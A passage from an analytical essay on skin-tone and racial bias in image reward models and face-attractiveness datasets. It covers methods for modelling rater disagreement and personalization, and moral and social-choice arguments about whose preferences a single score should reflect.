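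Xu regards the effects on HPS scores as negligible because they are tens of times smaller than the effects on the LAION predictor's scores. The two scorers use different scales, so this comparison is unreliable. On real faces, HPS scores differed by 0.0022 in favour of lighter skin. If HPS runs from 0 to 1 here, as the size of the numbers suggests, that equals 0.22 in the units that Wu and colleagues use. In those units, training Stable Diffusion on human preferences raised its score by only 0.33 to 0.58. Choosing the best of four avoids the scale problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. By that measure, HPS had the largest shift of any scorer on real faces.

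HPS was also the only scorer whose response clearly varied between racial groups. It gave higher scores to lighter versions of White and Middle Eastern faces but to darker versions of Black faces. Xu's test used only about 30 faces per group, so it could have missed smaller differences in the other scorers.

### How choosing the top score enlarges a small bias

Best-of-n selection magnifies a small gap between groups, much as a strict cut-off does in a beauty contest. Take the same two groups as in the contest example, with group A's average score a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If a generator draws both groups equally often, keeping the best image has this effect:

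| Images generated per prompt | Chance that the best one shows group A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 64 | 64% |

With more candidates, the winning score is further out in the tail, where group A is more common. Xu, Liu and colleagues showed ImageReward choosing from 64 images, so the last row is realistic.

Even a minute bias decides every choice when the candidates differ only in skin tone, but it matters much less when they also differ in sharpness, composition and match to the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues' 80% therefore doesn't mean that a scorer would choose a White person 80% of the time in ordinary use. Optimizing the noise can give the bias a larger effect than selection does, because it isn't limited to a few existing candidates and can keep changing a picture as long as the score rises.

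### Why the audits seem to disagree

Xu compared each photograph with altered versions of itself, so the experiment does not measure differences between the scores of different people's original photographs. Those differences determine whose picture a filter keeps. A scorer could penalise every edit and still give White people higher scores on average. Xu accepts that the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the racial rankings in Abdel Magid and colleagues' audit, because race involves hair and facial features as well as skin tone.

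The two sets of results suggest that skin tone alone does not explain the shift towards White faces. On Xu's generated images, HPS tended to select darker skin, yet optimizing generated images for HPS led the classifier to label most non-White people as White. HPS may respond to other features that CLIP associates with White people, or the optimization may have changed the images in ways that caused the classifier to mislabel people.

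Xu's warning about generated faces applies most strongly to filtering, where the pictures are mostly real. When a developer uses a scorer to choose among generated images, a quirk in how the generator draws darker-skinned people affects who appears in the chosen pictures, so an audit of that use should include the quirk in the effect it measures.

### Separating raters, images and the vision model

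A scorer's bias could come from the people who judged the pictures, the pictures themselves, or the vision model the developers started with. The vision model probably contributes, because CLIP moved 36% of non-White people to White without any training on preferences. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because PickScore and HPS both started from a large version of CLIP but had opposite effects on skin tone in real photographs. ImageReward started from BLIP, yet it ranked racial groups much as HPS did.

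ImageReward and HPS have similar preference data. Both relied on paid annotators and took most or all of their prompts from the same collection of Stable Diffusion users' requests. The shared bias could therefore come from the annotators or from the pictures. If Stable Diffusion made fewer errors in pictures of White people, annotators with no racial preference would still have chosen those pictures more often.

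The raters' preference for people of their own race seems unlikely to explain the scores. Wu and colleagues paid their contractors in Chinese yuan, so most of them probably lived in China, but pictures of Asian people scored lowest on HPS. The contractors could still have shared a preference for lighter skin or European features.

A decisive test would start with many images generated from ordinary prompts that don't mention race or sex. A varied group of people would record who appears in each image, then rate its technical quality and, separately, the person's attractiveness. Researchers could compare the images the reward model scores highest with a random selection to measure how much the model changes who appears. The two sets of ratings would show whether image quality or attractiveness could account for the change. Researchers would need to repeat the test with real photographs to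 study the model's effect when it is used for filtering.

To find the source of a bias, auditors would have to train several reward models, changing only the raters, the pictures or the vision model each time. Comparing two reward models built on the same vision model and trained on the same pictures, but with judgments from different people, would isolate the raters' influence. Changing only the pictures or only the vision model would isolate the influence of each.

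The existing datasets allow only part of this. Wu and colleagues did not record who made each choice. Kirstain and colleagues recorded this for Pick-a-Pic under anonymous IDs, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses those IDs to model the preferences of the 631 users with the most comparisons. But Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts and so saw different pictures, which could make two users' models differ even if their tastes were the same. To separate the effect of taste from that of the pictures, researchers need many people to judge the same images and a record of who made each judgment.

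## Training methods that keep raters' disagreement

If a dataset keeps the individual ratings, developers can train a model to predict the spread of ratings for each face, or the rating a particular person would give, instead of the average. Both approaches can improve predictions, but a more accurate model of people's tastes will also reproduce their prejudices more accurately.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

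The first section described two faces with the same mean of 3.4 but different ratings. A model that outputs a distribution gives each possible score a probability, so these faces get different targets. For the first, the target is 20% for a 2, 40% for a 3, 20% for a 4 and 20% for a 5. For the second, it is 60% for a 3 and 40% for a 4. Developers usually train such a model to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual shares p and the predicted probabilities q:

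KL divergence = sum over scores of p × log(p / q)

This is zero when the two distributions match.

Kalra and Peterson (2019), in *Photofeeler-D3*, tested the idea for Photofeeler, a website where people vote on one another's dating photographs. They trained versions of a network on 20,000 pictures of men and measured how well each predicted a picture's average attractiveness score from women:

| Output | What the network learns from | Correlation with average score |
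|---|---|---|
| One number | Average score | 0.393 |
| Ten categories | Average score, rounded | 0.475 |
| Distribution | All the votes for the picture | 0.513 |
| Individual voters | Each vote and who cast it | 0.545 |

More than half of the improvement came from replacing one number with ten categories, which adds no information about disagreement. Learning from the distribution added 0.038, and learning from individual voters added another 0.032.

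A distribution doesn't show who disagrees. If a panel is half men and half women, and all the men give a face a 2 and all the women give it a 4, the target is the same as for a face that half of each sex rates 2 and the other half rates 4. The spread can also come partly from some raters being more lenient than others. The current release of *MEBeauty* has a histogram for each face, but it uses the raw ratings, without the correction for generous and harsh raters that Lebedeva applied to the main label.

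Many datasets publish only one label per item. *SeedBERT* (Sampath, Lin and Morency, 2023) tries to recover a distribution from that label by training several copies of a language model, each standing in for one annotator, with different random starting values in the last layer. On an emotion-recognition test, the copies' majority vote was right 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model. The method may be useful for prediction, but the copies disagree because of their random starting values, and their disagreement need not match that of real people. If the two faces were each labelled only with their mean of 3.4, the method could not identify which one had divided the raters.

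### Modelling each voter or group

Kalra and Peterson trained their most accurate version in two stages. They first trained a network to predict the distribution of votes for each picture. They then froze that network and gave each voter an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts to help predict that voter's votes. A small second network took the picture's features and the voter's embedding and output a probability for each of ten score ranges. They trained it to give a high probability to the range containing the voter's actual score. To score a new picture, the system predicts the votes of 200 randomly chosen voters and averages them.

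The system therefore uses disagreement in training and averages it out at the end. This makes sense for a website whose pictures often have few votes, because the network can account for who cast them. But Kalra and Peterson tested only how well the system predicts averages, so it is unclear how much the system learned about any individual's taste.

The final version, trained on far more data, reached a correlation of 0.82 for women's attractiveness and 0.74 for men's. Kalra and Peterson say it is as accurate as 10 human votes, but that figure averages attractiveness with looking smart and looking trustworthy. For attractiveness alone, it was as accurate as 5 to 6 raw votes, or about three votes corrected for voting habits. Photofeeler's corrections give no weight to someone who always votes 1, for example, but the company keeps the method secret, so outsiders can't check how it treats voters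 with unusual tastes.

Developers can also train one model per group. Danner, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethically Aligned Deep Learning*, trained separate networks on Chinese and German ratings of the SCUT-FBP faces. Chinese raters tended to give higher scores to Asian faces, and German raters to European faces. Separate networks preserve this difference, which a single average would hide, but each network still predicts an average for its group. As the comparisons between countries showed, most disagreement about particular people seems to be within cultures, so this approach leaves most of it out.

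### Learning one person's taste from a few faces

In the earlier worked example, a perfect prediction of the panel's average would correlate with one person's ratings at 0.55. A perfect prediction of that person's stable taste would correlate at 0.77, the square root of the retest correlation of 0.60, because the ratings also contain unpredictable noise. Personalization could therefore raise the correlation by at most 0.22. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* cites a 60:40 split between shared and individual taste. With that split and the same amount of noise, predicting the average would give a correlation of 0.60, and personalization could add at most 0.17.

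Lebedeva, Ying and Guo (2022), in *Personalized facial beauty assessment*, found that a rater's scores in the MEBeauty dataset correlated with the average at 0.62 for women's faces and 0.54 for men's. To predict individual scores, they used meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. They divided each training rater's faces into two sets. The model adapted to the rater by reducing its squared error on the first set, and they used its remaining errors on the second to improve the starting point shared by all raters. After training on many raters, the model could adapt to a new person from a few ratings. They report that it outperformed earlier methods.

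An earlier method by Lebedeva, Guo and Ying reached a correlation of 0.54 after a person had rated 15 faces, and 0.61 after 35. Judging by the MEBeauty figures, this is about as good as using each face's average rating. The comparison is rough because the raters and photographs may have differed, and the average includes the person's own score. Unlike an average, a model can score a face nobody has rated.

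Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MetaFBP*, used meta-learning on SCUT-FBP5500. They first trained a network on each face's most common rating, which they preferred to the mean because "it does not take into account the opinions of minorities". They then froze most of that network and trained the final part to adapt to individuals. For comparison, they adapted an ordinary predictor using the same ratings from each new person:

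| Faces the new person rated | Ordinary predictor, adapted | MetaFBP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.807 |
| 25 | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| 50 | 0.799 | 0.813 |

MetaFBP had a large advantage with five ratings but almost none with 50. MetaFBP itself hardly improved with the extra ratings, which suggests that most of its accuracy came from taste the raters shared. Five ratings may have been too few to adapt the ordinary predictor without making it worse. Lin and colleagues would have needed to test that predictor without adaptation to show how much personalization added.

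These correlations are also higher than they would be in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues tested each person on equal numbers of faces that the person had scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, repeating faces when too few had a given score. Most people give few 1s and 5s, and testing on more of these extreme faces raises the correlation. On a different dataset, which had only 12 raters and kept four of them for testing, MetaFBP's correlation was about 0.50 whether people had rated five faces or 50.

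*DeepGeoFusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports statistically significant improvements on SCUT-FBP5500 after a person rates 10 faces. Much of the other recent work is about taste in images generally. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) shows that a simple linear formula for each user can predict that user's scores from a large model's internal features, without retraining the model.

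Developers can also choose better questions, since a picture that everyone rates alike reveals little about a person's own taste. Yang (2026), in *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging*, therefore selects pictures that divide people or that the user rates unusually, then combines the models of users with similar tastes. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), a language model interviews people about their preferences before a system predicts their ratings. The system outperformed all the other predictors, including humans, though its developers point out that people can't fully put their taste into words.

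Researchers disagree about whether to train models on shared taste first. *Rethinking Personalized Aesthetics Assessment*, which concerns judgments of people's physiques, argues that training first on collective preferences conflicts with predicting individual ones. Lebedeva and colleagues make a similar criticism of models trained on average ratings. But when a user has rated only five faces, a model has little besides shared taste on which to base its predictions.

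MEBeauty could support a more useful test than most datasets because it records both how attractive people find a face and whether they would date the person pictured. It has 72,531 dating ratings from 631 people, at least 364 of whom also rated attractiveness. Someone may agree that a face is attractive and still not want to date the person, so a dating service would want to know how far the two kinds of rating differ.

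### Predicting raters from their traits

A model can also work from a description of the rater instead of past ratings. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, studied judgments of how offensive a text is, from 0 to 4. They gave a language model the text and a few sentences about the rater, such as age, race, politics and experience of abuse online. They then trained it to reduce the squared error on each person's rating:

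| Information about the rater | Average error on individual ratings | Average error on variance between raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| ID only | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Demographic traits | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Traits and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The IDs may have failed because each person rated only about 20 texts and because the language model was poorly suited to using an arbitrary number. Fleisig and colleagues note that an earlier system using both IDs and demographic traits reached an error of 0.61 on the same dataset, lower than any in the table.

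Adding a single trait helped little. Adding only race left the error at 0.88, and adding only gender raised it to 1.0. Combining race, social media use and the rater's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem lowered it to 0.79, as low as with the full list of demographic traits. Developers may therefore be able to ask raters for less private information. Describing raters this way would probably help less with faces, because taste varies so much between people of similar backgrounds.

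Fleisig and colleagues also use their model to predict how members of the group that a text targets would rate it, since those members are often best placed to judge the harm. The error in predicting their average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. No group has a comparable claim to be right about attractiveness, so even with a model that predicts every rater well, developers would still have to decide whose rating a product should use.

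### Reward models that output a distribution

*PALATE* (2026), which describes a system that learns each user's taste in portrait retouching, points out that general reward models such as ImageReward and HPS keep no lasting record of individual taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called distributional preference learning. It estimates how widely an option's value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging, but doesn't identify individuals.

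The input is still a set of pairwise comparisons. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance for each option and treats the values as normally distributed. When A beats B, the training loss is

−log Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose A's mean is one point higher. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time, but if both are 2, it predicts only 64%. In the other version, the model gives a probability to each of several fixed values, so the distribution can have two peaks.

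If two options have the same mean, the model predicts that each will be preferred 50% of the time, whatever their variances. It therefore has to estimate how contested an option is from its results against other options, assuming that people's deviations from the mean are independent between options. That assumption is doubtful for two similar faces.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot answers. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the combined data did not record which question they had been asked. The researchers calculated r², the share of variation in value that the answers themselves explain:

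| Training data | Mean-and-variance model | Fixed-value model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected that the combined data mixed different standards. But the two columns can't be compared, and a single r² value is hard to interpret without a similar dataset as a reference.

They also tried choosing answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution instead of the mean. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The fixed-value model did so 32% of the time using its mean, but 13% using the bottom 1%. It judged helpfulness correctly 66% of the time either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

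This caution is sensible when a low value means an answer might be dangerous. With faces, it would give the harshest raters something close to a veto. If a few people strongly dislike dark skin, choosing by the lowest ratings would penalise darker faces more than choosing by the average does.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can recognise pairs of chatbot answers that people disagree about. It used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators compared each pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight. Much of the disagreement was a matter of taste. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors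 in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%.

Ordinary reward models clearly favored one answer even when annotators disagreed. One model, trained to predict average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner. The gap was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers and 0.86 when most annotators called a tie. A chatbot trained on these scores gets almost as much reward for following one side of a disagreement as for following a consensus.

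Training on every annotator's answer instead of the majority's made the scores less extreme, but didn't help the models tell contested pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues measured that ability as the chance of picking out the contested pair when given one of each, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on majority answers | 0.46 | 0.48 |
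| Ordinary, trained on all answers | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance loss | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance loss | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | – | 0.65 |

The earlier mean-and-variance method also predicted which answer people preferred with only 53% accuracy on MultiPref, compared with about 66% for an ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues avoided this drop by using more of what annotators had said. They used KL divergence to train the model to match the share of annotators who reported a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. A difference of less than half a point between two answers' values counts as a tie, up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. The method is an improvement, but with a score of 0.65, even the best model picks the wrong pair about a third of the time.

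A chatbot designed to respect disagreement could lose points in evaluation for not taking the majority's side. Many developers use a language model as a judge to compare chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner in 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as in the pairs on which people agreed (73%).

### Does higher agreement mean better measurement?

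Dataset builders may choose a rating method because it makes raters agree more. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings both by rating them and by comparing them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 when all rankings are identical), was 0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for comparisons. With five experts, these values imply that the average correlation between two experts' rankings was about 0.62 for ratings and 0.74 for comparisons.

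Part of the advantage could come from the number of judgments. For each quality they assessed, experts gave each painting one rating but compared it with about 24 others, which averages out more noise. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments. Comparisons also avoid differences in how people use a five-point scale and allow finer distinctions than whole-number ratings.

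Higher agreement would be an improvement if it came from less noise, but a loss if it came from suppressing private taste. Agreement between raters can't show which has happened, but repeated judgments can. In the worked example, halving either the noise or the private taste has nearly the same effect on agreement between two raters:

| | Correlation between two raters | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
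| Original example | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Half the noise | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Half the private taste | 0.35 | 0.53 |

If raters become more consistent with themselves as well as with one another, the new method is probably measuring their opinions better. If they agree with one another more but become less consistent with themselves, the method is probably hiding differences in taste.

Sampath and colleagues show that changing the question can reduce disagreement. They had five people watch each of 500 video clips and choose the speaker's main emotion. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.41, but it rose to 0.71 when annotators could select every emotion they noticed. Annotators who saw both happiness and anger no longer had to decide which was stronger, so the second question isn't a more accurate version of the first. Yes/no attractiveness labels can hide disagreement in a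 similar way.

Comparisons also produce scores with no natural units. Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix the 1–5 scale, then used comparisons to place the others. Two ways of calculating the final scores differed by 0.16 points on average when these paintings were fixed, and by 0.28 when they weren't. Dataset builders with the budget have good reason to collect both ratings and comparisons, repeat some of them, and record the rater's ID with each judgment.

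### Changing who rates

Recruiting more varied raters, or giving more weight to underrepresented groups, works well when groups have opposite preferences. If one group rates lighter skin 0.2 points higher and another rates it 0.2 points lower, the average of an equal mix shows no preference, though it doesn't describe either group.

It doesn't work when both groups lean the same way. In the survey of Black Americans discussed earlier, the penalty for each additional 10 percentage points of African similarity was 0.061 SD from White interviewers and 0.159 SD from Black interviewers. If Black interviewers have a share w of the total weight, the combined penalty is about

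w × 0.159 + (1 − w) × 0.061

Equal weights give 0.110 SD, almost the same as the 0.109 SD that Taddess and colleagues estimated for all interviewers together. Using only White interviewers would give the lowest penalty, but it would still not be zero, and hardly anyone would call such a panel fair representation. These figures can't predict the result for another panel, but no weighting of two penalties in the same direction can cancel them. A balanced panel is still worth having if the aim is to represent a population.

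### Removing a bias directly

Developers can instead train a model to give scores that differ from its raters' scores. Danner and colleagues fed the features from their networks trained on Chinese and German ratings into a third network. They trained this third network on computer-generated Asian, European and mixed faces to try to give every ethnic group the same average score at the same age.

That aim involves a value judgment. Danner and colleagues treat a lower average score for an ethnic group as a bias to remove, but allow older people to score lower than younger ones. Raters may be prejudiced about age too, and the ratings can't show which differences are acceptable. Equalizing the averages of ethnic groups would also leave in place any penalty for darker skin within each group.

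They report a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings for their ordinary predictor, but give no figure for the third network. Agreement with the original ratings would be a poor test of that network anyway, because if those ratings contain a bias, a network that has removed it should agree with them less.

*FairViT-GAN* (2025) uses adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to identify a trait such as ethnicity from the predictor's features, and the predictor learns to prevent this. *FairViT-GAN* acknowledges that a single universal score can't capture personal and cultural differences in taste. Hiding ethnicity also may not hide differences in skin tone between people of the same ethnicity.

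A stricter standard for colorism would require a face's score to stay the same when only its skin tone changes. Developers could train the model on lighter and darker versions of each photograph, giving every version the same target score, then test it on edited photographs of new people. This would address the penalty for darker skin within groups as well as between them. Developers would still have to choose the target score, because the original photograph's rating may already include that penalty.

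### Risks of personalization

When a new user has rated only a few faces, a personalized model has to rely partly on other people's preferences. Someone who doesn't share the majority's preference for lighter skin may therefore get recommendations that reflect it, at least until they have rated enough faces. If the model instead predicts the user's preferences from their demographic traits, it may stereotype them. Fleisig and colleagues warn against attributing one opinion to a whole group. They suggest using such predictions to find where more people's views are needed, not to replace those people. They also warn that detailed records could identify individual raters.

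With plenty of data, the model can learn the user's own colorism and reproduce it in what it shows them. It may still distribute attention more evenly than a single score would. Suppose an app could show each of the 60 people in Vera Cruz and Mullet's Maputo experiment only one of the three versions of a face. If it ranked them by a single score that followed the majority, all 60 people would see the lightest version. If it followed each person's taste, 63% would see the lightest, 20% the intermediate and 17% the darkest.

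Personalization would give darker faces some attention in this example, but the lightest version would still get almost four times as much as the darkest. To reduce that gap, developers of a dating app would have to override some of their users' preferences, for instance by requiring the model to ignore skin tone.

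## When an average rating is a defensible target

Whether a dating app should follow its users' preferences about skin tone depends partly on how it uses their ratings. An average rating can describe what a specific group thinks, predict what one person will like, or set a standard for choosing among people or images. An average that accurately describes the group can still be wrong for the other two purposes.

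Five people rated the face 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The mean, 3.4, is exactly their average opinion, but as a prediction of each rater's answer it is typically off by about one point, and by 1.6 for the rater who answered 5. If an app hides every profile that scores below 3.5, none of the five will see the person pictured, including the two who answered 4 and 5. If the same raters would have given a version of the photograph with lighter skin an average of 3.7, the person is hidden because of skin tone. The 3.4 still accurately describes the raters' average opinion, including their bias.

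### Describing opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, make a similar distinction for text datasets. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's builders write down one view and ask annotators to apply it. Röttger and colleagues think either can be useful. If builders choose neither, they argue, the data won't properly capture the range of opinion or consistently follow a rule.

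In one study, 60 people in three groups of 20 labeled 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.20. The second group had detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group judged whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech" but got only a short definition, and their kappa was 0.15. They seem to have relied on their own opinions instead, since they disagreed about much the same posts as the first group.

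Many attractiveness datasets probably resemble that last group, because raters get little more than a scale. LiveBeauty is closer to the prescriptive approach, because it describes in writing what earns a 4. Guidelines produce higher agreement, but this only shows that annotators can follow them, and a bad guideline could raise agreement just as much. Still, a written guideline states a standard that anyone can challenge, such as "internet celebrity" as the definition of a 4, while an average of personal tastes doesn't. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) also proposes recording which guideline each label rests on. For faces, that would show whether a low score came from acne scars or messy makeup.

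For descriptive data, Röttger and colleagues want builders to name the population they mean to represent and recruit dozens or even hundreds of raters from it for each item. They also argue that reducing the answers to one label defeats the purpose of collecting them. The second point seems too strict, because an average is a reasonable summary of a survey if the builder also publishes the spread of answers.

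### An equal say, and for whom

The usual defence of the average is that it gives every rater the same influence. Shirali and colleagues say that weighting people unequally requires a strong justification, which developers rarely have. They also think one shared model can be better than personalised ones when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Attractiveness is hardly such a case, but their point about weights applies whenever a developer needs a single score.

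Averaging reduces noise, and outsiders can check the average if they have the individual ratings. They can recompute it without one group of raters and see what changes. SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty make this possible, but CelebA's single labels do not. The same check is much harder on a trained predictor than on the average it learned from.

Averaging gives each rater an equal say, but it can leave out other people the ratings affect. Friends who vote on a restaurant also eat the meal, whereas the people in a face dataset usually have no vote on their own scores or on how anyone uses them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider how to represent the people an AI system will affect. Developers could sample them, as organisers do for a citizens' assembly, or let them elect representatives. At present,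 developers mostly hire whoever is available through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies.

Conitzer and colleagues work partly in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. They object mainly to developers adopting an aggregation rule without examining it. In their example, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
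|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count puts C first. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time, puts B first. When the majorities form a circle, as they do here, this rule drops the narrowest majority. All three rules use the same rankings, so what these voters collectively want is undefined until someone chooses a rule.

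Rules for combining ratings also differ in whether raters can gain by exaggerating. Suppose two people rate something 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The mean is 5, but the third person can pull it down to 4, closer to their own view, by answering 0. The median is 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by lying, but their honest 3 has no effect either.

Conitzer and colleagues propose that several people rank the same outputs and that developers combine the rankings with a named rule before training. This would make the choice of rule explicit, but developers would still have to decide which rule to use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that equal weighting, consensus and helping whoever is worst off express different moral priorities. It suggests that when the stakes are high, developers may need public participation or institutional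 approval for their rule, as well as good predictions.

### Keeping several standards

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that training on an average treats human variation as noise. They describe three alternatives for language models, which could also apply to ratings:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. For a face, this could be a histogram with some explanation of who gave which scores.
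- A steerable model follows a perspective that the user selects, such as the taste of a particular group.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If a fifth of raters gave a face a 2, the model would answer 2 a fifth of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge problems with each kind of pluralism. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, steerable pluralism can stereotype people by relying on broad group labels, and distributional pluralism repeats a population's harmful opinions in proportion. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a descriptive approach. This approach is useful for simulating a survey, but reproducing a population's prejudices is a poor way to decide how to treat people.

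The loss of variety does occur, at least in language models. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with the public's, before and after training on human preferences or instructions. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. Most of the other models they tested also moved further away.

If developers must have one score, Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling a jury of individuals and combining their ratings with an explicit formula. One family of formulas has a setting, α, for how much weight to give the least satisfied people:

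score = (average of rating^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

At α = 0 this is the ordinary mean. At α = 1, where the formula needs a special case, it is the geometric mean, and as α grows it approaches the lowest rating. The two faces that tied at 3.4 in the first section now come apart:

| α | Rated 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | Rated 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 3.33 |
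| No limit | 2 | 3 |

A high α makes sense when a jury is choosing a policy that all its members will live under, because it protects whoever likes the result least. When raters score faces, the same egalitarian rule protects the harshest rater at the expense of the person in the photograph.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that representing more groups does not remove bias. A system that faithfully reproduces every group's prejudices, they write, "gives bias a menu." They want developers to set a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let preferences vary above it. They answer the charge that this standard is itself Western by arguing that each part can be tested without appealing to public opinion, for example by checking whether a claim is true or a plan works. They reply to the charge that it is undemocratic by arguing that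 majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that in practice "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whoever was paid to annotate.

Their floor does not work very well for attractiveness. No outside fact makes one taste in faces correct, so by their own test most such tastes belong above the floor, where models may adapt to them. Lawfulness would exclude colorism only where the law forbids it. Competence is more helpful, because a filter for picture quality works badly if its scores depend on the sitter's skin tone.

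*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises preference data in general for recording what people choose but not why, so that moral disagreements look like differences in taste. With faces, many disagreements are differences in taste. But a rating of 2 from someone who feels no attraction looks the same as a 2 from someone who thinks dark-skinned people don't belong on the app.

The most sweeping position is that nobody should build certain scores at all. An employer has no legitimate need to rank most job applicants by looks, and a fairer average would not change that. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, raise a comparable question about government, asking whether there should be a supreme decision-maker before asking what single criterion one should use. The main argument against a complete ban on attractiveness scores is that researchers also use them to detect bias, as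 in the audits of image generators. That justifies building some predictors for research but not using them to screen people.

### Should prejudiced preferences count?

Counting every rating equally, whatever the reason for it, resembles a simple form of utilitarianism in which the best policy satisfies people's preferences most overall. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses a well-known objection by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A large, prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, and someone proposes removing the minority. Suppose removal gives each member of the majority one unit of preference satisfaction and reduces each minority member's by 1,000. If the majority is more than 1,000 times as large, adding up preferences favours removal.

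The utilitarian R. M. Hare thought such cases too far-fetched to test a moral theory. Chang answers that the example needs only a lopsided ratio, not extraordinarily strong hatred, and that the same problem arises in more ordinary cases, such as deciding whether racist preferences should count as even a weak reason for segregation.

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that people troubled by such cases give up on preferences and turn to rights too quickly, when they should first try to clean up the preferences. Chang describes Goodin's method as a set of "input filters" that exclude certain kinds of preference. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that people owe weight to one another's preferences out of general goodwill, which cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another.

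Harsanyi's filter would probably leave most skin-tone bias in place, since someone can find lighter skin more attractive without any malice. A distinction by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin fits better. He would count personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment or opportunities, but not external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In his example, a white applicant favours a segregated law school. The preference is personal if the applicant wants a better chance of admission, and external if the applicant despises Black people.

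On this view, a user's lack of interest in someone is a good reason to hide that person from that user, but not from everyone else. Ranking all profiles by average rating can hide the person from everyone, so that many individually harmless preferences limit what other people see and whom they meet. Chang similarly accepts a wish not to encounter pornography as a reason to restrict public displays, but not to dictate how others should live. A dating app could therefore collect every rating but restrict how it uses the average.

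The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring some of a person's preferences undercounts that person. Chang concedes that Dworkin assumes what he needs to prove when he claims that external preferences amount to double counting. Goodin replies more convincingly that the decision to add up preferences already limits which ones can count. If we add them up because everyone matters equally, we have no reason to include a preference that contradicts this. This reply works well against contempt for a group, but less well against a mere taste for light skin, which need not involve any belief about who matters.

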